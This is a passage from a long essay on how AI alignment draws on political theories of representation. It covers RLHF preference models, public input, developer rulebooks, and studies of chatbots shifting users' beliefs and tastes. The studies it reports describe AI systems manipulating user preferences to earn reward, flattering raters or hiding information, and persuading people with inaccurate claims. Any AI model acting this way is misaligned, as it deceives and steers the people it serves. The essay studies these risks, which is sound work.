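1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random a tenth of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

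| Lead of A over B | Chance that a rater prefers A | The same, if one answer in ten is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula's assumption, that each item has a hidden strength which people's choices reflect with some noise, as a useful approximation. Differences in strength must also add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and raters should prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. No set of strengths can fit raters who usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

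Disagreement between raters can produce the same reward scores as indecision within each rater. Suppose a developer asks everyone in the town of 60 homeowners and 40 renters to compare an answer recommending lower property tax with one recommending a rent law, and everyone chooses the answer that suits them. The tax answer wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher. The scores would be the same if all 100 people were undecided and each chose the tax answer six times in ten. In either case, a chatbot trained only to raise the score would recommend lower property tax to everybody, including the renters.

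The scores can also depend heavily on wording. A reward model fitted to students' choices in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem would score the certain outcome about 0.9 higher than the gamble if the question mentioned lives saved, and about 1.3 lower if it mentioned deaths. A single model trained on both wordings could learn how people respond to each one without learning which programme they want.

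The formula does not require raters' preferences to be fixed, since developers can collect new comparisons later and fit the scores again. But within one set of data, they usually treat every comparison as evidence about the same scores, so a rater who changed their mind halfway through appears to have made mistakes. The method also does not account for where a preference came from. A rater who prefers an answer because a politician recommended its policy last week counts as much as one who has supported that policy for thirty years.

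Raters are not obviously principals, either. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, so they judged how well a clip met someone else's goal. They had no say in how the researchers used their judgments and no power over the finished system. In that respect they were agents of the researchers. A company that trains a chatbot this way has evidence that the chatbot matches what hired raters approve of, which may not be what users want.

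### The public as principal

When many people rate answers and one system has to serve them all, the developer has to combine their preferences. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats this as a problem of democratic representation. Nobody can ask everyone about every issue, so the developer draws a sample in which each item is one person's ranking of the options on one issue. A rule then turns the sample into a single set of positions on all the issues, and Qiu studies how well these positions represent the whole population.

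For yes-or-no issues, Qiu measures this as the probability that a random person agrees with the chosen position on a random issue, which expresses the match assumption as a formula. In Landwehr and Schäfer's three-issue election, if the issues are equally important, party X's programme scores 0.6 and the winning party Y's scores 0.4. A majority vote on each issue would therefore choose X's programme, even though X lost the election.

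Qiu proves that a large enough sample will reliably show which positions have the most support, but more flexible systems need larger samples. A very flexible system can agree with the sample on the few issues the sample covers and still be wrong about the rest, much as a candidate can tailor a campaign to a few well-known issues. Halving the acceptable error requires a sample somewhat more than four times as large.

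More data will not remove every difficulty. Suppose a third of the public ranks three options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings of three or more options always meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Qiu proves similar results for rules that work from samples.

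Qiu assumes that each person has a complete ranking of the options on every issue, even issues they may never have heard of, and that asking about a ranking can reveal it without changing it. Qiu cites separate work on evolving preferences, so the assumption is a simplification, not a claim about human nature. The account of authority is less convincing. Qiu compares the sample of raters to a jury, to which citizens delegate a decision. But jurors get their authority from the law, while a developer who hires evaluators may get an accurate sample of the public without the public having delegated anything.

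Other projects ask members of the public directly for their views. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2025) surveys several of them. In the Recursive Public project, participants proposed short statements about AI policy and voted on one another's, and a language model summarized and grouped the arguments to help set an agenda. In Generative Social Choice, researchers gave a language model people's statements and opinions and had it write new statements that more of those people would support. Later, 84 percent of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

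That figure is impressive, but it has two possible explanations. The statements may have matched views that people already held, or people may have read a well-written statement and recognized themselves in it, as Saward's audiences do. Asking people afterwards can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to record people's views in detail beforehand, then show some of them an equally well-written statement of a slightly different view.

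### Deputies that vote for their owners

Some researchers have gone further and tried to build AI deputies that predict how a particular person would vote and then vote in their place. One team trained language models for this on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election. Lazar and Manuali describe such systems as "proxy agents acting on a principal's behalf". The idea depends on all three assumptions: that the person has a view on the question before the deputy votes, that they authorize the deputy to act on it, and that they are well represented if the deputy votes as they would have.

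Deputies could make many errors without changing a result. Suppose 520,000 people favour a law, 480,000 oppose it, and each deputy independently has a one-in-ten chance of voting the wrong way. About 100,000 deputies would vote against the wishes of the people they represent, but the errors would mostly cancel out, and the law would still pass by roughly 516,000 votes to 484,000. If instead a tenth of the supporters' deputies voted against the law and the opponents' deputies made no mistakes, it would fail by 532,000 votes to 468,000. Such one-sided errors are a realistic danger if everyone's deputy runs on the same company's model.

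Lazar and Manuali's main argument is that, even if the predictions were perfect, we should not automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves and not only for the decisions they produce. They also argue that AI systems should not replace the fair and transparent procedures people need when they disagree deeply and have unequal power. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but are more hopeful about using them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

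Another reason to agree with them about voting is that a deputy that predicts from last year's answers represents people as they were when they answered. The man who joined a union for the cheap insurance and came to care about other workers during a strike would have had a deputy that voted for cheap insurance. One could update the deputy after the strike, but if deputies had been voting on the strike, he might never have had much reason to think about it.

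LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, defines an alignment problem as one that can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from the "true objective of the principal(s)" or one side has information the other lacks. The definition doesn't specify whether a true objective can change. LaCroix stresses that the principals may include developers, companies, users and people who never chose to use the system, and that serving some of them can harm others. For instance, police software trained on biased arrest records most affects the communities with the least access to ways of correcting it. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a matter of governance, in which institutions must decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

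### Whose instructions count in developers' documents

For the most widely used AI systems, the developers have largely settled this themselves, and some have published their decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the contributors. In the online edition, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but excludes some specialized models and warns that Claude may not always live up to that vision.

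Anthropic names three kinds of principal: the company, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. The technology site The Decoder explains that these are parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, whereas in political science a principal is usually someone on whose behalf the agent acts. If a clinic builds a booking assistant on Claude and a man uses it to make an appointment for his mother, the clinic is an operator and the man is a user. The mother is not a principal in Anthropic's sense because she has given no instructions, even though the appointment is for her.

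The constitution therefore gives weight to authority, but it also refers to wants and wellbeing. According to passages quoted in *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness*, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want and consider users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. A student who asks for a finished essay the night before a deadline wants the essay, but might be better off learning to write one. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, which is a reason to let the student choose. These instructions can apply even if the student's wants change or first form during the conversation. Anthropic asks Claude to balance those wants against other things, not just satisfy them.

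OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It organizes the company's guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

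The Spec relies most explicitly on authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI had earlier explained that each instruction has a level of authority. Users can generally override a default rule against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them, but they cannot override the rules against helping to build a bomb.

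A new part of OpenAI's Spec covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. This resembles the assistance game, in which the robot treats the human's actions as evidence of what the human wants. But OpenAI does not assume, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did, that a fixed parameter, θ, lies behind the evidence. OpenAI also values human agency, which it describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value would make little sense in the assistance game, because a human who already knows θ perfectly needs no help to understand what to choose. The value of care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, is closer to a concern for wellbeing than for preferences.

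Microsoft's approach puts more weight on control. On 14 September 2026, the company released a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and opened it to public consultation. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

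These rules rest on people's authority to stop a machine, not on whether it gives them what they want or what is good for them. The assistance game is almost the reverse, with a detailed theory of what people want and hardly any theory of their authority. A rule that a model must accept shutdown works the same way whether people's preferences are fixed, changing or confused. But people have to decide when to shut a model down, and they will base that decision partly on whether they like what it has been doing.

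## AI systems that change what their principal wants (2024–2026)

An AI system can satisfy people by giving them what they want, or by getting them to want what it can easily provide. The assistance game leaves out the second possibility because θ, the parameter that describes what the human wants, never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let θ change and asked what alignment would then mean. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the assistance game.

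### When θ can change

Models of reinforcement learning usually include a rule for how the machine's actions affect the world. In Carroll and colleagues' model, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the rule covers the person as well. For a state of the world *s*, a person described by θ and an action *a*, it gives the probability of each combination of next state and next θ:

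T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be worth a lot to someone at one time and little later. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so learning a fact and acquiring a taste both change θ.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to recommend books over ten sessions. He likes long histories, and if the assistant recommends them, he rates each session 6, for a total of 60. The assistant could instead use the first session to get him interested in thrillers, which it is better at choosing. He would rate that session 4 and give each of the other nine an 8, for a total of 76. But by his original taste, a session on thrillers is worth only 2, so the total is 4 + 9 × 2 = 22.

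If developers train the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's ratings, it will change his taste. Changing his taste scores 16 points higher than leaving it alone if we judge each moment by what he wants at that moment, but 38 points lower if we judge every moment by what he wanted at the start. We could know everything about his tastes and still not know which total to use.

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single way of acting is best by every set of wants the person could come to have. They also point out that people may judge two mathematically identical cases differently. If the man had started with thrillers and the assistant had drawn him to long histories, the numbers could be the same, but many people would call the change an education.

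### Eight objectives

To compare objectives, suppose that under his new taste a session on histories is worth 2 and the introductory session is worth 4. Without the assistant, he would browse in a library, which is worth 5 a session under either taste, and he would continue to prefer histories.

| What the assistant does | Total by his original taste | Total by his new taste |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends histories | 60 | 20 |
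| Changes his taste, then recommends thrillers | 22 | 76 |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Wants used to judge | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those he has in each session | changes his taste | rewards influence that makes him easier to please |
| Final reward | those he has at the end | changes his taste | ignores his earlier objections |
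| Initial reward | those he has at the start | recommends histories | holds him to wants he might outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | those he would have had without the system | recommends histories | gives no credit for improving his wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | those he has in each session, with any influence on them forbidden | recommends histories | may permit very little |
| Myopic reward | those he has now, for this session only | recommends histories | overlooks later costs |
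| Privileged reward | one set that the designer considers correct | depends on the designer | somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | every set he could come to have | does nothing | often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward adds up people's satisfaction as they experience it, which may make it seem the natural choice. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come close to optimizing it. In the example, changing the man's taste lowers the reward by 2 points in the first session and raises it by 2 in each later one, so the change raises the total if there are at least three sessions. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of wants and an irreversible change. If the person's average long-run reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans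 far enough ahead will always make the change.

Planning only one step ahead would protect the man's taste here, but it would not prevent every kind of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

Final reward has the advantage that people often judge better in hindsight, but the system may have shaped that hindsight. Suppose the man hated his introduction to thrillers and rated it −20. His real-time total would be −20 + 72 = 52, which is less than 60, so a system maximizing real-time reward would leave his taste alone. Under final reward, the session counts as 4, its value by his new taste, and the total is still 76. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, because raters judge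 an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore win a comparison by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Initial reward protects the man in the example but can harm people in other cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If Charlie approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. This objective also allows a system to change people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although this changes what he wants and makes him miserable.

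Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both rely on what would have happened without the system. This prevents much of the influence that people might object to, but what someone would have come to want anyway is not necessarily good. Some influence is also desirable, such as a tutor's effect on a pupil's interests.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is clearly beneficial. The system must do at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that cannot be made better under one set of wants without becoming worse under another. In the example, recommending histories fails because it is worth only 20 under the taste for thrillers, compared with 50 for doing nothing. The man does not have that taste and would acquire it only if the assistant gave it to him,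 but it prevents the assistant from giving him what he asked for. Changing his taste fails under his original wants, and no mixture of histories and thrillers passes either.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They doubt that a neat solution exists, but note that people help one another acceptably without one. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about how one's wants change. For example, the man might have told the assistant to surprise him but not to try to turn him into a thriller reader. A reward function that only rates sessions cannot represent this instruction.

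### Limits on influence

Later work has tried to add such instructions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran 2026) represents beliefs separately from preferences and divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. This distinguishes a man who reads a thriller because he is tired from one who no longer thinks of himself as a reader of history. The paper also separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how the system presents options, because companies choose the design.

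They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, but only within limits on how it may change that person. One limit caps how much conflict the system may create between the layers. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how strongly the person, looking back, would reject what happened.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences the person has at the end, and the man who now loves thrillers will look back without regret. Protection would therefore have to come mostly from other limits, such as those on manipulation, and somebody has to decide how strict they should be. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch, but separating beliefs from preferences is an improvement. Telling the man about a good history he has missed is different from weakening his interest in history, and a single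 θ obscures the difference.

Researchers can also influence what people say they prefer without trying to change what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about getting raters to express preferences in the way a training formula assumes. A rater who watches a clip of a taxi in heavy traffic might give it a low rating because the taxi made little progress, or a high one because the driver did as well as anyone could. If the formula assumes one standard and the rater uses the other, the system will learn the wrong preferences. The approach still assumes a true reward function behind the rater's answers, so it is more helpful for people who know what they want than for people who are still deciding.

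### Political opinions

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested whether chatbots can change political opinions. The larger one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes.

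On average, opinion moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. The models tested were leading ones in May 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

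Information mattered more than personal tailoring. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model details about the person added less than half a point on average. This fits the economists' view that persuasion often changes people's beliefs about a policy without changing their ends, as when the mother in the earlier example learned about leaded petrol. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies, not the beliefs or ends behind them.

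The information was also often wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to concentrate on information, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims. People whose goals stayed the same could still have ended up supporting a policy that would defeat those goals.

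Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Developers use reward models to make chatbots more helpful, and this experiment shows that reward models trained to predict opinion change can make chatbots more persuasive.

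About a month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift.

In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support moved by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They estimate that political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

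Lin and colleagues found larger effects among 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. Canadians who had talked to a chatbot promoting Mark Carney were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked to one promoting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The chatbot promoting Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points, but here too the effect was smaller, at 2.5 points, when the chatbot was instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

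How long these effects lasted is less certain. Lin and colleagues compared each person's later change with their immediate one and estimated that about a third of the American shift remained after more than a month. A direct comparison of the people assigned to the two chatbots gave a similar figure, 26 percent, but could not rule out that nothing remained. By then the effect was smaller and fewer people responded, so even a real difference would have been hard to detect.

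Participants in these experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which might have made them more careful than they would be with an assistant they trusted. On the other hand, few voters will choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about pensions, and those who do will also hear opposing arguments.

### Beliefs, and which ideas people consider

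Chatbots can also improve people's beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that presented evidence against it. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand he values this at −100, but afterwards he values each further dose at 100. A system that maximizes real-time reward will convert him if it has at least three steps. The numbers would be the same if the system instead cured Bob of a false belief. We approve of the chatbot in Costello's experiment because the conspiracy theories were false, and a record of Bob's satisfaction doesn't contain that fact.

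Writing assistants can influence opinion without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

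*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from those an opinionated assistant offered. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, though its explanation fits Zaller's view that people's opinions depend on which considerations come to mind. A writer who believes that social media both connects families and spreads lies may finish an essay more enthusiastic about social media if every suggestion was about families, without learning or accepting anything new.

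### Values and tastes

Researchers have found it harder to show that chatbots change people's ends. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to conversations in which a chatbot argued for a moral position. Their moral judgments shifted, and the change was still present 14 days later. Most participants were largely unaware of the influence.

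The researchers describe this as a change in core moral values, but people can change a moral judgment without changing their values. Someone who learns how a factory farm treats its pigs may judge meat-eating more harshly without caring any more about animal suffering than before. The researchers suggest that chatbots persuade people so well because they can tailor their arguments precisely, and a good argument can change a person's judgment by changing their factual beliefs.

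*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how much priority people gave to different values, which is closer to measuring ends. After a conversation of at most ten minutes, participants gave personal concerns 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more priority than a control group that used AI without conversing with it. The effect was moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and temporary, and the researchers compare it to a nearby magnet pulling a compass needle aside. The conversation probably made some values more prominent in people's minds without replacing the others.

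Even a temporary shift matters if someone makes a lasting decision before it fades. It is also a problem for developers who use chatbots to ask people about their values, because the conversation may affect the answers.

Using AI may also change how much people want to use it. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect could have been brief. Some may have learned that the AI was a better listener than they expected, which would be a change in belief rather than in what they wanted.

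*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through twelve sessions over three weeks and reported that an AI that flattered and agreed with its users made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. This effect would make it misleading to judge an assistant by whether its users would be worse off without it. In the book example, an assistant that spoiled the man's enjoyment of the library would seem more valuable to him even if its recommendations never improved.

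### Users who hand over their judgment

In most of these experiments the researchers decided what the chatbot would try to do, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In the cases involving value judgments, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was "toxic", and accepted its verdict without considering what they thought was acceptable.

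Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

These figures count opportunities for influence, not changes in people. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048 percent of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent that the user had acted against their own values. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it because it did not sound like them. The researchers found no user in that week's data whose value judgments had become distorted.

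Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of approving ratings than average. This is consistent with the idea that training on approval can reward a system for taking over people's judgment, as it rewards the assistant in the book example for changing the man's taste. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of reply. Using the model to choose among possible replies made little difference to how often Claude took over the user's judgment, which suggests that the reward model did not discourage the behaviour or strongly encourage it.

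The ratings varied with whether users recognized what had happened. Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations included some in which users had made value judgments that didn't reflect their own values. These conversations, and those in which users had acted against their values, received less approval than average, probably because the users often expressed regret. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more approval than average, and most of these users continued to hold those beliefs. The study could detect distorted value judgments only if users noticed them and said so in the same conversation. It would therefore tend to miss the people whose values had changed most completely, since they, like the man who now loves thrillers, would have no reason to complain.

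## What the constructivist argument implies for AI alignment (2024–2026)

Disch argued that voters' agreement with a politician proves little if the politician helped to form their opinions. Similarly, if users adopt an AI assistant's idea of what is good for them, they will usually approve of the assistant, so their approval cannot show that it serves them well. Disch was writing about politics, so applying her theory to AI is an inference, though a short one.

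### When approval is good evidence

Approval can still be informative. If a man asks an assistant to move a dental appointment to Thursday and is pleased with the result, his approval is good evidence, because the assistant did nothing to make Thursday suit him. But if a woman talks to an assistant every evening for a year about whether to leave her job, then leaves and gives it the top rating, the assistant may have helped her work out what she wanted or talked her into leaving. She might give the same rating in either case.

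A developer could learn more by also collecting ratings from people the assistant has not influenced. In the earlier book example, the man rates a session on thrillers 8 after the assistant has changed his taste, while someone who still had his original taste would rate it 2. The 6-point difference measures how much his approval depends on the change, but it does not establish which rating to trust. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from economics, distinguishing satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that goes with a commitment people have thought about, endorse and can still revise.

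Some raters may have no preference to begin with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply Converse's and Zaller's ideas to two sets of ratings used in alignment research. One rater scored the same exchange three times, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one the maximum harm score and the other zero.

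In the first set, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In the second set, the less consistent raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones did. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. It is not yet known whether excluding these raters would produce a better chatbot.

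Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating and rewording some questions, and relying most on answers that stay the same. This would address much of Converse's worry but less of Disch's. A rater whom an assistant has steered for years might answer every version of a question the same way, so consistent answers are evidence of a settled preference but don't show who helped to settle it.

### Delegates and trustees again

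If approval is unreliable, a developer might instead build a system that serves people's long-term interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this "trustee" approach with a "delegate" approach, which follows people's expressed preferences. Both names come from the old debate about political representatives.

The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) to vote on policies for them. The main results cover ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as fluoridating water. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for that person, and the researchers' formula picked the vote with the higher total.

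In one version, the model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers multiplied the scores for successive periods by 1, α, α² and so on, where α lies between 0 and 1 and a higher α gives more weight to the future. Suppose that for one voter a new pension scheme scores 40 in the first period, while taxes rise, and 70 in each of the other five, and that having no scheme scores 60 in every period. If α is 1, the scheme totals 390 and having no scheme totals 360. If α is 0.2, the totals are about 57 and 75. The trustee supports the scheme only if α is above about 0.71, so the person who sets α determines how the trustee votes.

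Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of each policy, without mentioning any voter. The table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched this default view. The trustee figures are for the settings that gave most weight to the long term.

| Model or group of imaginary voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
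| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

When the models acted as trustees, their votes moved towards their own opinions, mostly at the expense of Republicans and people with low incomes. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. On policies where experts agree, the trustees usually moved closer to the experts, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but impose the model's bias on contested ones.

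The evidence for the first half of that trade-off is weaker than it looks. On all five settled questions, every model's default view already matched the experts'. The votes may therefore have moved towards the experts because the models agreed with them, which is also why the votes moved towards more immigration. A better test would use questions on which the model's default view is wrong.

The study also had no real voters whose votes or interests could confirm the results, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge. The delegate and trustee roles differed in more than whose judgment decided, and Rehfeld objected to this kind of mixture. For example, a retired woman with no grandchildren might vote for a school tax because she thinks children deserve good schools. A delegate could predict that vote, but a trustee that estimates what the tax would do for her might vote against it.

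Both roles face the constructivist problem, because the delegate assumes that the person already has a view to predict and the trustee assumes that the person already has interests to estimate. Over thirty years those interests may change, and the policy may help to change them. Someone who votes against a pension scheme at 40 may depend on it at 70 and oppose any cut to it. The trustee has to score the sixth period by what the person wanted at 40 or by what they want at 70, just as the book assistant's designer had to choose between the man's old taste and his new one. Fulay and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but they warn that a general move towards trustees could concentrate decision-making among the companies that provide the models.

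### "This is what users want"

The biographies in that experiment described people selectively, and different details might have produced different votes. Developers also describe users selectively whenever they train a chatbot on ratings and say that it gives users what they want. In Saward's terms, this is a representative claim, and the five parts of his model fit it fairly easily.

| Part | A developer's claim that its chatbot gives users what they want |
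|---|---|
| Maker | the developer |
| Subject | the chatbot, or the developer itself |
| Object | users as the reward model portrays them |
| Referent | the actual users, including everything the ratings leave out |
| Audience | customers, investors, regulators and the users themselves |

The hired raters do not appear in the table because they only supply information for the portrait. The developer decides what to ask them, how to combine their answers and what to call the result. The developer is therefore the maker, even if it describes itself as just measuring.

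Applying Saward's scheme to developers is an inference, but some researchers already acknowledge part of it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how about a thousand Americans helped choose principles for a chatbot. It refers to "explicitly circumscribing a public", which means deciding whose views count. A Nigerian who uses the resulting chatbot belongs to the referent, the actual people being represented, but had no part in how they were portrayed.

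Chatbots also make claims of this kind about individuals. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), leading models systematically fail to distinguish when a user's stated preferences settle what to do and when they don't. Suppose a traveller has said that she likes morning flights and low fares, and the only cheap flight leaves at night. An assistant that books it "based on your preferences" has decided for her that price matters more and attributed that decision to her. When such a model combines many people's preferences, it can report a consensus that isn't in the data.

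The traveller can at least object, because she knows what she said. Users in general would find it much harder to contest a reward model, which most of them will never see. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that training on written principles is better in this respect, because the public can understand and debate a document more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters. A user who thinks the developer has misdescribed people like her can point to the sentence that does so, but reading the document gives her no power to change it.

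The political scientist Henry Farrell uses Pitkin to make a similar complaint about efforts to bring democracy into AI. In 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for a process in which a representative group of people would discuss how AI systems should behave, although the results would not bind the company. Farrell's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* identifies this with what Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which a small body resembles the public as a map resembles a country. He suggests that engineers like the idea because they are used to making compressed copies of complicated things. But this kind of representation only provides information, and in Pitkin's words it "entails neither authorization nor accountability". The public has not delegated anything to the group, which has probably disbanded by the time anyone wants to complain about its conclusions.

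Farrell also quotes Pitkin's remark that such representatives are supposed to reflect opinions their constituents already have, which is the priority assumption. Farrell and Han reject that assumption in a longer essay, *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025). They argue that people form their political preferences in families, associations and other groups, and learn through these groups to bargain with opponents they will meet again. They would rather study how AI affects such lasting groups than use it to collect opinions more efficiently.

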